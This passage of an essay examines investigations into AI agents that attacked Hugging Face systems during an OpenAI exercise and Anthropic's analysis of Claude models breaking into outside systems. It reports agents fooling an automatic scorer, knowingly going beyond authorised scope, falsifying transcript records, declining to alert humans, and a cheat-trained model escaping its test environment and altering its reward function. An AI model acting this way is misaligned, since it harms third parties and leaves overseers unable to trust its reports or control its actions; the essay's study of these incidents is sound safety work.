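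The agents' later behavior offers some further support. One agent, which had coordinated much of the work on fooling the scorer, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the exercise, and it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. An agent that wanted Hugging Face's data for its own sake would have had no reason to lose interest. Activity then fell across the whole group, but this is weaker evidence because a large share of the agents had stopped running at the same moment, probably shut down by something external.

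The desire to pass doesn't explain everything either. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then decided that it already had almost no chance of passing and wrote "Sacrifice rational." An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behavior, but the investigators did not look into it.

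#### Whether the agents knew

An agent that mistakenly believes an attack is part of its task has a different motive from one that knows the attack is unwanted. The investigators used AI classifiers on 10 to 30 transcripts to see whether the agents understood that their conduct was unwanted, and found strong evidence that they often did. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task.

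This knowledge seldom changed what the agents did. One did refuse to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept going but avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request data, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). A more typical agent accepted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

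In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none of those agents did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one.

These motives are surprisingly easy to recognise. Students who face an impossible exam may also cheat, help one another and point out that everyone else is doing it. Interpreters should be a little cautious about this resemblance, because the agents learned to write from people and may describe an unfamiliar drive in familiar words. But the agents' actions fit their words quite well. Agents gave up their own chances for others, and they kept working on the scorer when they already had the flags.

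The investigation also does not explain why the agents wanted so much to pass. It attributes the attack to that wish, but how training had produced the behaviour was outside its scope. Karpathy suspects that rewarding models for solving tasks leaves them with an urge to guess how each task is scored. This fits the case very well, but nobody has shown that it is what happened.

#### What could be wrong with the conclusion

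The agents had altered some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained false records of what an agent had done. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned fooling the automatic scorer, not people. But a skilful alteration would be hard to detect, so Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that they missed some.

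They also had too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. It produced well over a thousand pages, and they checked what they could by hand. It made errors that they took some time to notice. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so its summaries may be too charitable. Davidson's interpreter needs charity to get started, but an investigator also has to question a subject's account of itself.

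Copies of the model the investigators used had taken part in the attack. The investigators never caught it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes, but that no human could have done the work in the time available.

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the seven questions the investigators would answer, and it could remove confidential material from their report. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, which is why many passages are paraphrased. Wijk and colleagues say they wanted companies to remain willing to invite outsiders, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

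The conclusion about the scorer still seems fairly safe, because it rests on several kinds of evidence that would be hard to fake together. The agents discussed the scorer in public messages and in private reasoning, and spent days on projects that make little sense without it. The finding that they rarely thought about evading human detection is less secure, because it depends on an AI model having found little, and the investigators say the model could have missed a few stronger examples.

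### How Anthropic explains its own models

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic investigated similar incidents with its own models and reached a partly different explanation. The paper covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. In all four, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had given the model access to the real internet.

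Here a false belief may explain much of the harm. A model that believes it is in a simulation can attack a computer without meaning to hurt anyone. In the Opus 4.6 case, the model had accidentally broken its intended target, which made the exercise impossible. After eight failed attempts to leave the exercise, it looked for another way to finish. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three.

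But someone can be to blame for a false belief. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to *motivated reasoning* and partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The Japanese news site ITmedia describes motivated reasoning as a tendency to interpret contrary evidence in a way that preserves one's original hypothesis. Smith would be guilty of it if his desire for chocolate led him to sincerely believe, at the checkout, that this particular bar wouldn't give him hives.

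Such a model is harder to interpret than one that is simply mistaken. An interpreter may read that the model thought the target was simulated, but still has to ask whether it would have given up that belief faster if the evidence had pointed to an easier way to finish. Researchers could test this by rerunning the exercise with clear proof that the target was real. A model that was simply mistaken should stop. Many of OpenAI's agents would presumably have continued, since they knew they were outside their task and attacked anyway.

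The environment was partly to blame too. ITmedia reports that in one case a real website had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, which would have made it hard for anyone to tell what was real. In AISI's test of Mythos 5, however, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain what the model did.

Anthropic could search far more widely than the investigators at OpenAI. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then found the fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It went on to search about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found nothing else as severe. This is good evidence about how often such incidents leave visible traces, but the search, like the investigation at OpenAI, relied on an AI model to recognise misconduct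 by models of its own kind.

A company that investigates its own product also has a stake in what it finds. Mistakes and bad set-ups are easier to fix and admit than a model that knows what it is doing and doesn't care. Anthropic could have given a more flattering diagnosis than motivated reasoning, which counts in favour of the one it gave. It has also agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents independently. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. This gives METR more time and broader access than its staff had at OpenAI.

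### The ape's position, with better instruments

People who study an AI more capable than they are resemble, in some ways, the chimpanzee that watches the field researcher. But the chimpanzee can only watch, while a model's makers can usually inspect its network, run it again from the same starting point, and retrain it to see what changes.

Retraining a model can provide evidence about its motives that observation alone cannot. ITmedia reports that Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which a model could earn reward by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to escape from its test environment, attacked internal and third-party systems, and altered its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor the models Anthropic had released did anything comparably dangerous.

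Anthropic concluded that rewarding a model for cheating often enough can give it a tendency to take long series of potentially harmful steps to finish a task. The comparison is strong evidence for this, but it doesn't show that such training caused the incidents, and Anthropic expects that misbehaviour has other causes too. Still, a zoologist couldn't run a comparison like this to find out whether a chimpanzee's aggression came from its upbringing, because the same animal can't be raised twice.

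These advantages depend on access, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack lacked much of it. They couldn't rerun the main model. They didn't have time to read the huge written record themselves, and its subjects had altered parts of it.

The subject may also know that it is being observed. The field researcher knows that the chimpanzee watches her, but she has no reason to mislead it. OpenAI's agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and at least 20% of them expressed clear interest in tampering with the record. They mostly left their chains of thought alone, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. One agent wrote in passing, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The agents' idea of the scorer was crude and partly wrong, but they had formed it by studying a paper that people wrote about the test. Future models may learn from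 the investigators' report which alterations people noticed and where they looked.

Unlike the chimpanzee, researchers can *steer* the model they are studying by adding or subtracting a direction in its internal activity while it runs. If they find the direction associated with being tested, they can suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points to Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, in which simple steering was more effective than complicated methods.

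The method works only if the direction is the right one. A model that behaved well after the change might be trustworthy, or it might still suspect a test in a way the researchers hadn't found. Believing that nothing is real can also cause harm, as in the four incidents where Claude's instructions described a simulation. An interpreter who sees how a model acts when it thinks it is being tested, and when it thinks no real person can be hurt, may still not know how it would act when it believes the situation is real and nobody is watching.
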